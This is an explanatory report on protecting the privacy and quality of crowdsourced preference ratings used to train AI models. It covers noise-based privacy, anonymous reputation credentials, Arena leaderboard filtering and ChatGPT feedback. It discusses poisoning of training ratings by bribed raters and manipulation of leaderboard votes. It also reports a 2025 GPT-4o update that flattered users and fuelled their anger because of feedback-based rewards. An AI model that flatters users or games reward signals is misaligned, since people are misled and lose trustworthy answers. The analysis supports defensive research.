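Randomised response has the same effect as replacing some of a rater's choices with coin tosses. If a share t of her choices get through and coin tosses replace the rest, her report matches her real choice with probability t + (1 − t)/2. Setting this equal to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) gives

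t = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

At ε = 1, t is 0.46, so the noise does as much damage as replacing 54% of the ratings with coin tosses.

If the rater is correct with probability p, her report is correct with probability p′ = tp + (1 − t)/2. Rearranging gives

2p′ − 1 = tanh(ε/2) × (2p − 1)

For an honest rater who is right 90% of the time, 2p − 1 is 0.8. Adding noise at ε = 1 reduces this to 0.37, so she appears to be right only 68.5% of the time. Someone who clicks at random appears to be right 50% of the time with or without the noise.

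Crowd quality q depends on the square of 2p − 1, so the noise multiplies q by t², which is 0.21 at ε = 1. The number of ratings needed per question is proportional to 1/q, so the developer needs about 4.7 times as many.

That rule applies to large numbers of fairly weak votes, but noise hurts a small panel of good raters more. With noise at ε = 1, a majority vote needs 25 honest raters to be as accurate as a majority vote of three without noise.

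The noise also makes gold questions less effective, since the device can't exempt them without a way to identify them. With noise at ε = 1, the company would need about 125 gold questions per rater to separate honest raters from random clickers as well as 20 did in the earlier test.

### Why noise increases the need for links

Using agreement between raters beats majority voting once (l − 1)(r − 1)q² exceeds 1, where l is the number of ratings per question and r is the number of linked questions per rater. Noise multiplies q² by t⁴, which is 0.046 at ε = 1. If l stays the same, r − 1 must be about 22 times as large to reach the same threshold.

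| ε for each rating | Apparent reliability of an honest rater | Increase in ratings needed (1/q rule) | Linked questions per rater needed, with q = 0.2 before noise and five ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90% | None | 8 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.2 times | 11 |
| 2 | 80.5% | 1.7 times | 20 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 4.7 times | 139 |
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 16.7 times | 1,738 |

Karger and colleagues derived the threshold without considering privacy noise. The last column comes from putting the noisy value of q into their formula and is not a result they report. Their formula should apply unchanged, because independent noise lowers each rater's reliability but keeps it constant, as their model assumes.

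A session of six questions with five ratings each would never pass the threshold at ε = 1, even if every rater were perfect. The median Community Alignment rater's 67 comparisons would pass if at least 45% of the crowd were honest and the rest clicked at random. Without noise, about 10% would be enough. A developer can link fewer questions by buying more ratings for each one. In the table's example at ε = 1, 20 ratings per question would reduce the number of linked questions needed from 139 to 30.

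But linking more of a rater's answers also weakens her protection, because the privacy losses add up. Suppose a developer promises each rater a total ε of 10 and divides it equally among her ratings. Each extra question then makes all of her answers noisier. With five ratings per question, the threshold is easiest to pass when records cover four questions, and it gets harder to pass as they grow longer. Even at four questions, about 63% of the crowd must be honest.

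*Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy*, published in 2018, studied how to estimate workers' quality from answers that the workers had randomised themselves. A trusted collector can instead score raters on their real choices and add noise afterwards. Quality control then works as well as it would without noise, but the company holds the real choices, which the local method would have hidden from it.

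### Raters who skip the noise

To correct for local noise, the developer divides the observed difference between A and B by t. At ε = 1, t is about 0.46, so each report counts about 2.2 times. An honest rater gains no extra influence, because her noise cancels the increase on average. But a rater who skips the noise and always reports A counts as much as about 2.2 honest raters who prefer A.

Suppose a bank controls 100 of 1,000 raters and the other 900 are evenly split. If the 100 choose A but let their devices add the noise, the developer's corrected estimate is 55% for A, the same as if nobody had used noise. If they bypass the noise and send A every time, the estimate rises to 61%. At ε = 0.1, each rater who did this would count as much as 20 honest raters, and 50 of them among 1,000 could raise the estimate to 100% for A even if the other 950 were evenly split.

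Cheu and colleagues proved that no better correction can remove this weakness. They considered every local method in which each of n users sends one message about a two-way choice, and an attacker who controls m of the users. For any such method, there is an attack that makes it unable to reliably distinguish an evenly split crowd under attack from an honest crowd in which A's share is

1/2 + a term of order (1/ε) × (1/√n + m/n)

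The term with 1/√n is the error that the noise causes even without an attack. The term with m/n comes from the attack, and it is about 1/ε times the m/n error that the same people could cause just by lying about their preferences. With more than two possible answers, the attack can do more damage, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

The theorem's lower bound on the error is modest. With 10,000 raters, 500 of them controlled by the attacker, and ε = 1, the error is at least 3.7 percentage points in at least one case in 78, either with the attack or without it. The simple attack on randomised response typically shifts the estimate by more, about 5.4 points.

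Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that users' devices really run the approved software, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted collector. Linked gold questions can also help detect raters who skip the noise. At ε = 1, even a perfect rater who added the noise would get 85 or more of 100 gold questions right less than 1% of the time. An honest rater who skipped it would score that high 96% of the time, so a very good score would be suspicious. A bribed rater could still avoid detection by skipping the noise only on questions about mortgages.

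### Corruption before and after the noise

Several theorists have studied how training ratings that are both private and partly corrupt affect a language model. They distinguish a rater who lies before her device adds the noise from someone who changes the report afterwards. A rater who bypasses the noise fits the second case, because she controls the report directly.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, were the first to prove separate bounds for the two orders that cover both RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization. If an attacker controls a share α of the ratings, their general bound contains a term of √α for corruption before the noise and c(ε)√α for corruption after it, where

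c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) = 1 / tanh(ε/2)

This is the same factor of about 2.2 at ε = 1. If the data cover every relevant kind of comparison well enough, α replaces √α in both terms. *SquareχPO* (2025) reduced the term for later corruption to √(c(ε)α) and dropped the assumption of a simple linear model.

The best current bounds come from Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They limit how much worse the trained model can be than a chosen comparison model, measured by the reward its answers earn. Leaving out constants, the limits are

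- corruption before the noise: κ × (c(ε)√(log(N/δ)/n) + α)
- corruption after the noise: κ × (c(ε)√(log(N/δ)/n) + c(ε)α)

Here n is the number of ratings, N is the number of candidate models, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The factor κ is larger when the data cover the comparison model's answers poorly. More ratings shrink the term containing n, but not the term containing α. If 5% of ratings are corrupt and ε is 1, the corruption term is 0.05 for the earlier kind of corruption and about 0.11 for the later kind.

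So the order matters, and Weng and colleagues show that the difference is unavoidable, apart from the factor κ. They also prove that the difference remains when a model keeps learning from new users' choices. But they assume that each rating has the same independent chance of being corrupt. Zhou and colleagues allow for an attacker who inspects the dataset and picks which ratings to change, as a sponsor interested in one subject would be more likely to do. Weng and colleagues leave the general version of that problem open.

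Ordinary maximum likelihood training picks the reward model that makes the observed ratings most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues could only show that it works well when privacy is weak, so they designed a correction. Weng and colleagues proved that it is close to the best possible method at any ε above zero, provided it accounts for the known flipping rate. In a small test at ε = 0.5, it did about as well as two specially designed methods.

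The experimental evidence on the order of corruption and noise is limited. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,697 financial questions, each with a riskier and a safer answer, and treated the safer one as preferred. They trained GPT-2 Large, an old model, on this data with 10% of the labels corrupted. Another model compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before preference training. At ε = 1, the trained model won 69.6% of the comparisons when the corruption came before the noise and 65.4% when it came after. At ε = 0.5, it won 64.4% and 58.6%, respectively. The gap at ε = 1 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

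The share of wrong labels is a simpler explanation that also accounts for these results. When corruption comes first, the noise turns some corrupted labels back into correct ones. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of labels end up wrong if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that a model trained on more wrong labels does worse.

*SquareχPO* points out that with central noise, the labels can be corrupted only before the collector adds the noise.

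### What noise hides that removing names does not

Noise protects a rater's individual choices even after someone has worked out which row in a dataset is hers, when removing her name no longer helps. Local noise also protects her choices from the annotation company, which knows her name even if the published file omits it.

A trained model can reveal its data even after names are removed. Qi and colleagues trained a model on average survey answers from anonymous respondents in different regions and found that an attacker with access to the model's parameters could often tell which region a record came from. Noise can limit how much one label affects the model, but it can't hide a whole region's preferences if the model's purpose is to learn them.

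Adding noise to a rater's choices protects only the choices. It doesn't hide that she took part, how fast she worked, what she wrote in an explanation, or that a reviewer accused her of cheating. When the rater is an ordinary user, it also doesn't hide the conversation being rated. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Randomising which answer that person preferred would do little to protect their privacy. Cho and Sun instead protect the whole record, including the question and both answers, by adding noise when training the reward model, though the collector still has to see the conversation.

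A publisher can randomise demographic fields in the same way as ratings. In the earlier example of a questionnaire on age, gender, education and country, with ε = 3 for each field, all four published values would be correct for only about 23% of raters. Someone searching for a colleague's exact combination would usually miss that colleague's row. But the published country would be correct for only 41% of raters, so comparisons between countries would need many more raters.

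## Cryptographic reputation without linkable records

A company can use a rater's reputation without being able to link her ratings if she holds her own record and proves facts about it. She might prove that her gold-question score is above the pass mark and that nobody has banned her, without showing the score, a name or a pseudonym. Cryptographers have built working prototypes of such systems. Gold questions work as well as they do under a lasting pseudonym, but the company can no longer compare raters' histories.

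### Proving a score without showing it

An ordinary certificate identifies its holder whenever she shows it, because it has the same number or signature each time. With an *anonymous credential*, she instead sends a new proof each time that she holds a valid certificate with certain properties. Nobody, not even the company that issued the certificate, can tell whether two proofs came from the same holder.

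Anonymous credentials rely on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a woman wants to convince him that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour she would have to guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

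Modern versions replace the rounds of questions with one short message, and they work for almost any statement that a computer can check. A rater's software can prove that the company registered her record and that the record contains at least 16 correct answers to 20 gold questions and no ban. The company's server checks the message, which reveals only that these statements are true.

A rater who holds her own record has a reason to delete the bad marks in it. The company often finds a bad rating after she has logged off, and it doesn't know whose record to change. Early *anonymous blocklisting* systems solved this problem only for bans. In BLAC, a user proves that she wrote none of the posts on a list of banned posts, and the proof takes her computer longer as the list grows. A later system, PEREA, checks only her most recent posts, so the site must limit how often people post or make everyone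 wait until the moderators catch up.

### How zk-promises works

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, designed a more flexible system for sites such as Wikipedia, where an anonymous editor's account should suffer if moderators later reject an edit. The same steps would work for a rater:

1. The company registers the rater, and her software creates a record of her score and ban status, which she keeps. A public bulletin board holds only a *commitment* to the record. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the contents, and she can't change them unnoticed.
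2. When she submits a rating, her software makes up a random number, called a ticket, and adds it to a list inside her record. The ticket gives the company a *callback*, a way to change her record later without knowing whose it is. She also sends a commitment to the new version of her record and a proof that it follows correctly from a valid old version.
3. To penalise the rating, the company posts its ticket on the board with an encrypted instruction, such as "subtract 3", which her software can read.
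4. Her software goes through every open ticket in her record. For each one, it proves either that the ticket is on the board and that it has carried out the instruction, or that the ticket is not there.
5. Before she can rate again, she proves that her software has completed this check recently, for example within 24 hours, and that her score is still high enough.

She can't skip an awkward ticket, because the list is sealed inside her record and the proofs cover all of it. She can't pretend that a posted ticket is missing either, because her software would have to prove that the ticket's number falls in one of the gaps between posted numbers, which the board's operator publishes. She also can't restore a copy of her record from before the penalty, because she reveals each version's serial number when she replaces it, and the operator rejects any number it has seen before.

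### A gold question marked a week later

Suppose a rater gets a gold question wrong and an expert marks it a week later. The company posts her ticket with an instruction to record one more wrong answer. When she next wants to work, her software has to find the ticket, record the wrong answer, and prove that her score is still above the pass mark. If it isn't, she can't produce the proof, and the company never learns who has dropped out.

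All of a rater's gold answers still count towards one score, so the test is as strict as it would be under one lasting pseudonym. But the penalty comes late. If 10% of questions are gold, a clicker has submitted 180 ordinary ratings by the time she has answered 20 gold questions, and she can submit more while the expert is marking. The company can reduce the damage by limiting how many ratings newcomers can submit. In Shih and colleagues' example, an editor with a low score may make one edit a day, and an editor with a score above 10 may make ten.

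The company also has to decide how long tickets stay valid. Shih and colleagues suggest 24 hours for Wikipedia, where editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours. If experts take a week to mark answers, tickets would have to last perhaps ten days. A rater who gives 50 ratings a day would then have about 500 open tickets. Checking them at roughly 0.6 seconds each would take her computer five minutes a day, or about three in batches.

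A single ticket for each session would cut this to a few seconds. It would also make it harder for raters to learn which questions were gold, because a rater would see only the session's total. With a ticket for every rating, her software can show her which answers changed her score, and she could warn other raters about those questions. A single ticket would give her less privacy, though, because the company could link all her ratings from that session.

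Shih and colleagues measured their prototype on an eight-core desktop computer from 2021. Proving permission to act took 0.32 to 0.37 seconds on boards that could hold between 65,000 and four billion tickets, and checking one ticket took 0.54 to 0.64 seconds. The server verified a proof in 2.8 milliseconds and handled 268 requests per second, or about 23 million a day. Each message was smaller than 750 bytes. A board with 65,536 record versions took up 2.1 megabytes, and one with the same number of posted tickets took up 8.4 megabytes.

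For English Wikipedia, they expect 114 million tickets a year but mistakenly give times for a board that holds only 67 million. The mistake hardly matters, because proving permission takes only 0.025 seconds longer on the board that holds four billion.

*ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises zk-promises for putting a heavy load on users' computers and for handling frequent updates poorly, but it is presenting a rival system. A third of a second of computation is also very little for a rater who spends two minutes reading, even if her old laptop takes five times as long.

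### AVeCQ, a system for paid crowdwork

Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *AVeCQ*, designed a system specifically for crowdsourcing. A registration authority checks something like an identity document and gives each worker a certificate. Her quality score is

score = a / (a + b)

where *a* counts her answers that matched the final answer and *b* counts those that didn't. Both start at 1, so a newcomer has a score of 50%. A client in the paper's main example requires a score above 75%, which a newcomer could reach by first getting three answers right on less demanding tasks.

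The client updates the score without seeing it. A commitment to a number x has the form C(x, r) = xG + rH, where r is a secret random number and G and H are fixed public points on a mathematical curve. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

C(x₁, r₁) + C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

If the worker was right, the client adds a hidden 1 to her hidden *a* and a hidden 0 to her hidden *b*. The client also has to prove that it followed the published rule, so she can check the update even if it keeps the final answer secret.

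Showing her score would be simpler, but it would link her tasks. A client that sees 173 right and 29 wrong on Monday, then 174 right and 29 wrong on Tuesday, has very probably dealt with the same person twice. A rounded percentage reveals less, though an unusually high or low one would still stand out.

If she reused the same commitment, the client that last updated it would recognise it in her next task, even with the score hidden. She adds a hidden zero with fresh randomness each time, which changes the commitment but not the score inside. To stop her going back to an older, better score, every submission includes a tag calculated from the stored commitment and her secret identifier. If she reuses a stored commitment, the tags match.

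AVeCQ requires more computation on the worker's computer than zk-promises does. Generating the worker's proof took just under 23 seconds on a 40-core server, in a setup with room for about eight million scores, and the client verified it in 24 milliseconds. For questions decided by majority, the client needed about four seconds per worker to prove that it had updated her score correctly. A complete image-labelling task with 39 workers took less than eight minutes, and a product-review task with 128 workers took less than 18 minutes.

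The prototype ran on test versions of the Ethereum blockchain. At prices from 24 January 2023, a worker would have paid $3.68 in fees to submit one response on the real network. In the paper's main example, a correct answer earns 0.0001 ether, then worth about 16 cents, so she would have lost about $3.50. Most of the cost comes from using a public blockchain, and a company could avoid it by running the board on its own server, as zk-promises allows. Workers would then have to trust the company to run the board properly and to pay them. AVeCQ's blockchain program pays workers automatically.

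AVeCQ also lets a dishonest client inflate an accomplice's score. Only the worker checks her own update, and she has no reason to complain if her new score is too high. Damle and colleagues suggest rewarding outsiders who find false updates, since the proofs are public. That wouldn't stop a bank from setting a real task that only its own people answer. They would agree on the answers beforehand, match the majority every time, and arrive at a finance project with excellent scores.

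### What the company can no longer do

With zk-promises, a rater could prove that her score lies within a band, not just above a pass mark. The developer could then give someone between 80% and 90% a weight of about 1.7, by the ln(p / (1 − p)) rule, instead of counting everyone who passes equally. The weights would come from gold questions, because the developer couldn't fit a Dawid–Skene model to the ratings without knowing which votes came from the same person. It also couldn't find two accounts that had made the same ten mistakes.

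The company has to decide in advance what the record should count. Shih and colleagues allow several scores in one record, so a rater could have separate ones for medicine, law and finance. But if the company later suspected bribery over mortgages, it couldn't sort each rater's old ratings by subject. If the majority decided what counted as right, the AVeCQ score of the honest dissenter from the earlier example would settle near 66%, and she would fail the 75% requirement. Nobody could look at her history and see that she answers consistently.

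Old ratings are the hardest to deal with. Banning a rater through one ticket leaves her other ratings in the dataset. If the company discovers in June that a rating from March was dishonest, the ticket for that rating has expired, so the company can't even ban her.

A company could build limited deletion into the design by holding ratings back until their tickets expire. It would then accept and pay for only those whose author returns to prove that she submitted them and is still in good standing. A banned rater couldn't claim her recent ratings, so they would be discarded, but her older ones would remain. An honest rater who lost her laptop might lose a week's pay. Shroyer's *Wispy*, a prototype that adds zk-promises to the messaging app Signal, provides part of this design by letting users prove later that they wrote an anonymous message.

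Another option is to hide less by giving each user one fixed pseudonym per group, as in *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can link a user's pseudonyms in different groups. To enter a group, she proves that she isn't banned there or in any other group whose bans it enforces. If each annotation project were a group, a company could link a rater's work within a project and still keep her out of the next one if she were banned. Her computer would have to produce more proofs as the company enforced bans from more projects.

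| What the company wants to do | zk-promises, one ticket per rating | AVeCQ | One pseudonym per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up gold scores across projects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban a rater from later projects | Yes, until the ticket expires | Only through a low score | Yes |
| Fit agreement models and find colluders | No | Only within one task | Within one project |
| Delete all of a rater's past work | No | Only within one task | Within one project |

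A company could give each rater a hidden score that carries over between projects and a visible pseudonym that lasts for one project. *Wispy* already offers pseudonyms on top of zk-promises, so this is technically possible. For most annotation work, it looks like a better compromise than making every rating unlinkable, because many agreement models only need a rater's ratings to be linked within a project.

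### One credential per person

A ban works only if the banned rater can't register again, and cryptography alone can't prevent that. Damle and colleagues rely on their registration authority to do so, while Soler and colleagues assume an identity provider that prevents duplicates. Somebody therefore still has to check documents, which creates a risk of theft, but the authority doesn't learn what anyone rated.

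*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. An issuer would check a person's wallet once and hand out a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on websites. This limits identities per person only if wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, which they don't yet do. In the ideal version, people would prove directly that they hold valid identity data and would have one pseudonym per site. Porcelli writes that each piece of the ideal version exists on paper but that none can be deployed yet. Neither version would help raters who have no EU wallet, such as a rater in Manila.

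*πCreds* (2026) suggests running a language model privately inside protected hardware to recognise people who register twice, on the grounds that a model good at identifying anonymous people should also be good at spotting duplicates.

A person with a single credential can still rent it out. Porcelli mentions that people rented out their keys on Idena, a system that tested whether its users were human. Anonymity makes renting harder to notice, since the company can't see that an account has moved to another country or that its accuracy has suddenly fallen. Suppose a rater has answered 1,900 of 2,000 gold questions correctly and rents her credential to someone who clicks at random. The renter could answer about 250 more gold questions before the overall score fell below 90%. If 10% of questions are gold, that is 2,500 ratings. A score based on only the last 50 gold questions would fall much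 faster, and zk-promises is flexible enough to support one.

### A crowd large enough to hide in

A proof hides the rater only among people who could have produced it. Shih and colleagues require at least two honest users for any anonymity, and a real project would want many more. Duguépéroux and Allard (2020), in *From Task Tuning to Task Assignment in Privacy-Preserving Crowdsourcing Platforms*, warn that a worker's combination of skills, location and interests can be unique. If a project is open only to cardiologists who speak Tagalog and 12 of them have registered, the company has at least a one in 12 chance of guessing who gave a rating. A high pass mark shrinks the group further. Shroyer points out that bans also shrink it, and that a malicious moderator could ban honest people to expose those who remain.

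The explanations raters write can identify them, however good the proofs are. *Wispy* doesn't protect against someone who recognises a rater's writing style or opinions. Shroyer suggests having a language model rewrite the text, but a rater who did that would look like the cheats that annotation companies dismiss for using AI.

The rater's computer is another weak point. Shih and colleagues assume that users hide their network addresses, for example with the Tor browser. They also warn that anyone who seizes a user's device, or obtains its data by court order, can see any of her actions whose tickets haven't expired, so longer marking times expose more of her work. If the company takes a screenshot every minute or records her network address, it can link her ratings without breaking any cryptography.

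Payments can also link a rater's sessions. AVeCQ encrypts the worker's payment address, but the client can read it and would recognise an address that the worker used twice. An annotation company that pays into bank accounts would have the same problem. It could let raters build up a hidden balance and withdraw round sums, so that a payment of $50 didn't point to any particular session.

### Use by late 2026

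No AI annotation platform appears to have announced a system of this kind by late 2026. Simpler anonymous tokens are widely used. For example, Cloudflare and Apple have deployed Privacy Pass, which lets people skip website puzzles without identifying themselves. Its tokens carry no reputation score and show only that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device.

Researchers have begun to apply the stronger methods to AI. *Trustless Feedback* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a five-page conference paper on zero-knowledge proofs for crowdsourced RLHF. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes hiding the identities and scores of experts who rate documents for AI systems, because public ratings expose them to bribery, coercion and retaliation.

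Some developers are instead building reputation systems with linkable records. A prototype on the website of ETHGlobal, which runs programming contests, permanently records each annotator's accuracy on a shared ledger so that she can take her reputation to another platform. She would no longer depend on one company's database, but anyone who could read the ledger and knew which entry was hers could follow her entire career.

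## Public leaderboards, user feedback and Community Notes

Three large systems already collect judgements from the public, but they differ in how they link those judgements to the people who made them. The leaderboard Arena lets people vote without an account. Companies that run chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, often from users who have logged in. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, gives each contributor a lasting alias. Its contributors rate notes that add context to other people's posts rather than answers from AI models, but AI developers face the same problem of telling honest disagreement from bad faith.

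### A test for unusual voters on Arena

A visitor to Arena writes a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Arena then reveals the names. It ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Visitors write the questions, so Arena can't mix in gold questions. Normally only one person sees each pair of answers, so Arena also can't use agreement models, which compare voters on the same item. The video leaderboard used to allow such comparisons, because people on Discord could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

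Arena can still compare people who judged the same two models on different questions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test that does this:

1. For each vote, take all earlier votes on the same two models and find the share, p, that were at least as favourable to the second model. If one earlier voter in five preferred the second model and the new voter does too, p is 0.2. If she prefers the first model, p is 1.
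2. Add up −2 ln p over all her votes. In this example, a vote for the second model adds 3.2 and a vote for the first adds nothing.
3. At five random points during her first 100 votes, compare the total with a limit that ordinary voters would rarely exceed. The points are random so that nobody can plan around them.

Suppose every pairing she sees is like the one in the example and she always picks the unpopular model. At the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried, her total after ten votes is 32, under the limit of 35. After twenty votes it is 64, above the limit of 60. Someone who picked at random would add 1.6 per vote on average, while the limit rises by about 2.5 per vote. The test would miss this person unless the pairings were much more lopsided, so it is better at finding people who steadily vote against everyone else than people who vote without reading the answers.

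Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 voters who entered repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" 100 times, and on 25 ordinary voters. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the unusual voters, or about half, and one of the ordinary ones. The paper describes this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged voters who were unusual. Unusual voters would be much rarer in practice than in this sample. If one voter in 100 were unusual and the same error rates held, only about 12% of flagged voters would be unusual. Because the trial included only 25 ordinary voters, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%.

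The test requires linking each voter's votes, which Arena did by network address. As on Mechanical Turk, several honest people may share one address, and a person gets a new one when their phone switches from home wifi to a mobile network. The test needs only a running total and a count for each address, so Arena could run it without storing who voted for what. But then it couldn't remove the earlier votes of anyone it flagged.

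Most people also vote too rarely for the test to work on them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a log of about 1.8 million Arena votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each. The busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that the researchers studied most closely, or roughly 60 or 70 each. The few people who vote often enough for the test to work also have the most individual influence.

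A different check suggests the votes are decent on the whole. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons, looking up facts as they went. Visitors agreed with the students 73–83% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 79–90%. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama model in 81% of comparisons, and the students did so in 87–89%. A gap of that size would appear if about 18% of visitors clicked at random. It would also appear if visitors tried to judge well but missed factual errors, which is how Chiang and colleagues explain most of the difference.

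### Voter labels in Arena's published data

Arena has published votes several times, with different kinds of identifiers. The first release, in July 2023, contained conversations from over 13,000 people, with a code for each person. The August 2024 log that Chen and colleagues used has identifiers that the operators derived from network addresses and then scrambled. For the July 2025 release, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, lists a session code among the main fields but no user code.

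| Release | Votes | Includes conversations | Label for the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33,000 | Yes | A code for each user |
| August 2024 | 1.8 million | No | A code derived from the network address |
| July 2025 | 140,000 | Yes | A code for each session |

The first release was the riskiest for voters because its codes link all of a person's questions together. The 2024 log avoids this by leaving out the conversations, but someone could still recover the original IP addresses from the scrambled ones unless the operators mixed in a secret value. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, so a computer can scramble all of them and look for matches.

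The 2025 release includes conversations again but links them only within a session. About 70% of its votes are the first in their session, so the average session contains about 1.4 votes. One session has 118, but most are far too short for the test of unusual voters. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, anyone can audit the leaderboard using the public data. An outsider with the 2025 data can recalculate the scores but can't check whether Arena was right to exclude a particular voter.

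Arena itself can link much more. Its *Privacy Policy* covers account details, network addresses, device identifiers and votes, and allows the company to share users' content and "other personal information" with the developers of models on its site. According to its *FAQ*, though, Arena de-identifies anything it shares with developers or the public. A voter who wants to stay anonymous to the developers has to rely on Arena keeping to that practice, which the policy doesn't guarantee.

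### What the voter codes revealed about honest voters

Chen and colleagues used the identifiers in the 2024 log to examine a question unrelated to cheating, which was why visitors were rejecting both answers more often. In 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. One possible reason was that a more critical public had replaced the early enthusiasts.

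The identifiers let the researchers test this. Voters whose identifiers appeared over at least a month, 24,508 in all, became harsher by 1.9 percentage points a month. In their first recorded votes, each month's newcomers were also harsher than the previous month's, by 1.25 points on average. A changing crowd therefore can't be the whole explanation. People seem to expect more from a chatbot as chatbots improve. Both comparisons required linking each person's votes, since even identifying a first vote requires knowing that the voter hasn't voted before.

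Such a change can mislead a company that looks for bad faith by comparing new ratings with old ones. An honest rater who rejected many answers in 2024 would look unusual compared with 2023 ratings. A test based on which model wins is less affected, because the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change during 2024.

Correcting for the change doesn't require linked ratings. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues used votes on pairs that didn't include that model to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same with unlinked ratings by having people judge a few unchanged answers every month.

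### Close rankings, filters and logins

A small number of poor votes can matter because the best models are often nearly tied. A five-point lead on Arena's scale means one model should beat the other 50.7% of the time. Over 5,000 votes, this is 36 more wins than an even split, and chance typically shifts the count by 35. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Huang and others that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that, in an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes from an attacker could alter the ranking.

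Arena publishes margins of error and treats models as tied when their margins overlap. When two leading models swap places, it matters little to readers who accept these ties, but companies that advertise being first have less reason to accept them.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, a paper from December 2024, describes two kinds of defence: stopping bots before they vote, and finding abnormal users afterwards and removing their votes. Its authors got past Arena's bot checks in October 2024. Arena has since added several filters of the second kind, and some of them don't require links:

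- In July 2025 it strengthened a filter for repeated questions, which keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common ones. This removes about 10% of all votes. It would reduce the influence of someone typing "hi" 100 times without Arena having to know that it was one person.
- It also strengthened a filter for conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. This removes less than 4% of votes.
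- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Arena has to link each user's votes to do this.

Arena did not report how many users the third filter removed. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently to all votes and reported that the rankings barely changed. This is mildly reassuring about the rankings, but it doesn't show how many bad voters the filters miss.

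Arena was also adding logins in early 2025, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. By April 2026, people needed an account to choose which models to talk to or to use the image and video sections. The list of features requiring an account did not include anonymous text comparisons, and Arena's *Product Changelog* mentions no change to that between May and October 2026.

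More votes on Arena now come from people with accounts. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of chats in which the user chose a model into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began counting the results towards its rankings. These chats require an account, so Arena can link votes by the same person more reliably than it could by network address.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* prohibits bad-faith votes, paid votes and second accounts. But anyone with a permanent email address can open an account, so a banned voter can easily return. A stricter check would protect the ranking better but would probably drive away many people who cast only two or three votes.

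### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

A company that runs a chatbot can link each logged-in user's feedback clicks to an account, and no one else needs that link. The company can use it to limit any one person's influence. If 1,000 users click once each and another clicks 200 times, that one user supplies a sixth of the feedback. Counting each account once would fix this.

The company could first limit how much each account can contribute, then remove the account labels before training. The people who train the model couldn't then use those labels to link clicks to accounts, although the accompanying conversations may still identify the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but it does not mention whether OpenAI removes account labels first or limits each account's contribution.

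OpenAI wrote that account after a failed update. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

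Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores one point less than a frank answer on the main signal but two points more on the additional thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer still scores higher overall, because the flattering one gains 0.5 points and loses 0.75. If it makes up half, the flattering answer gains 1 point and loses 0.5. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though nobody had changed the main signal.

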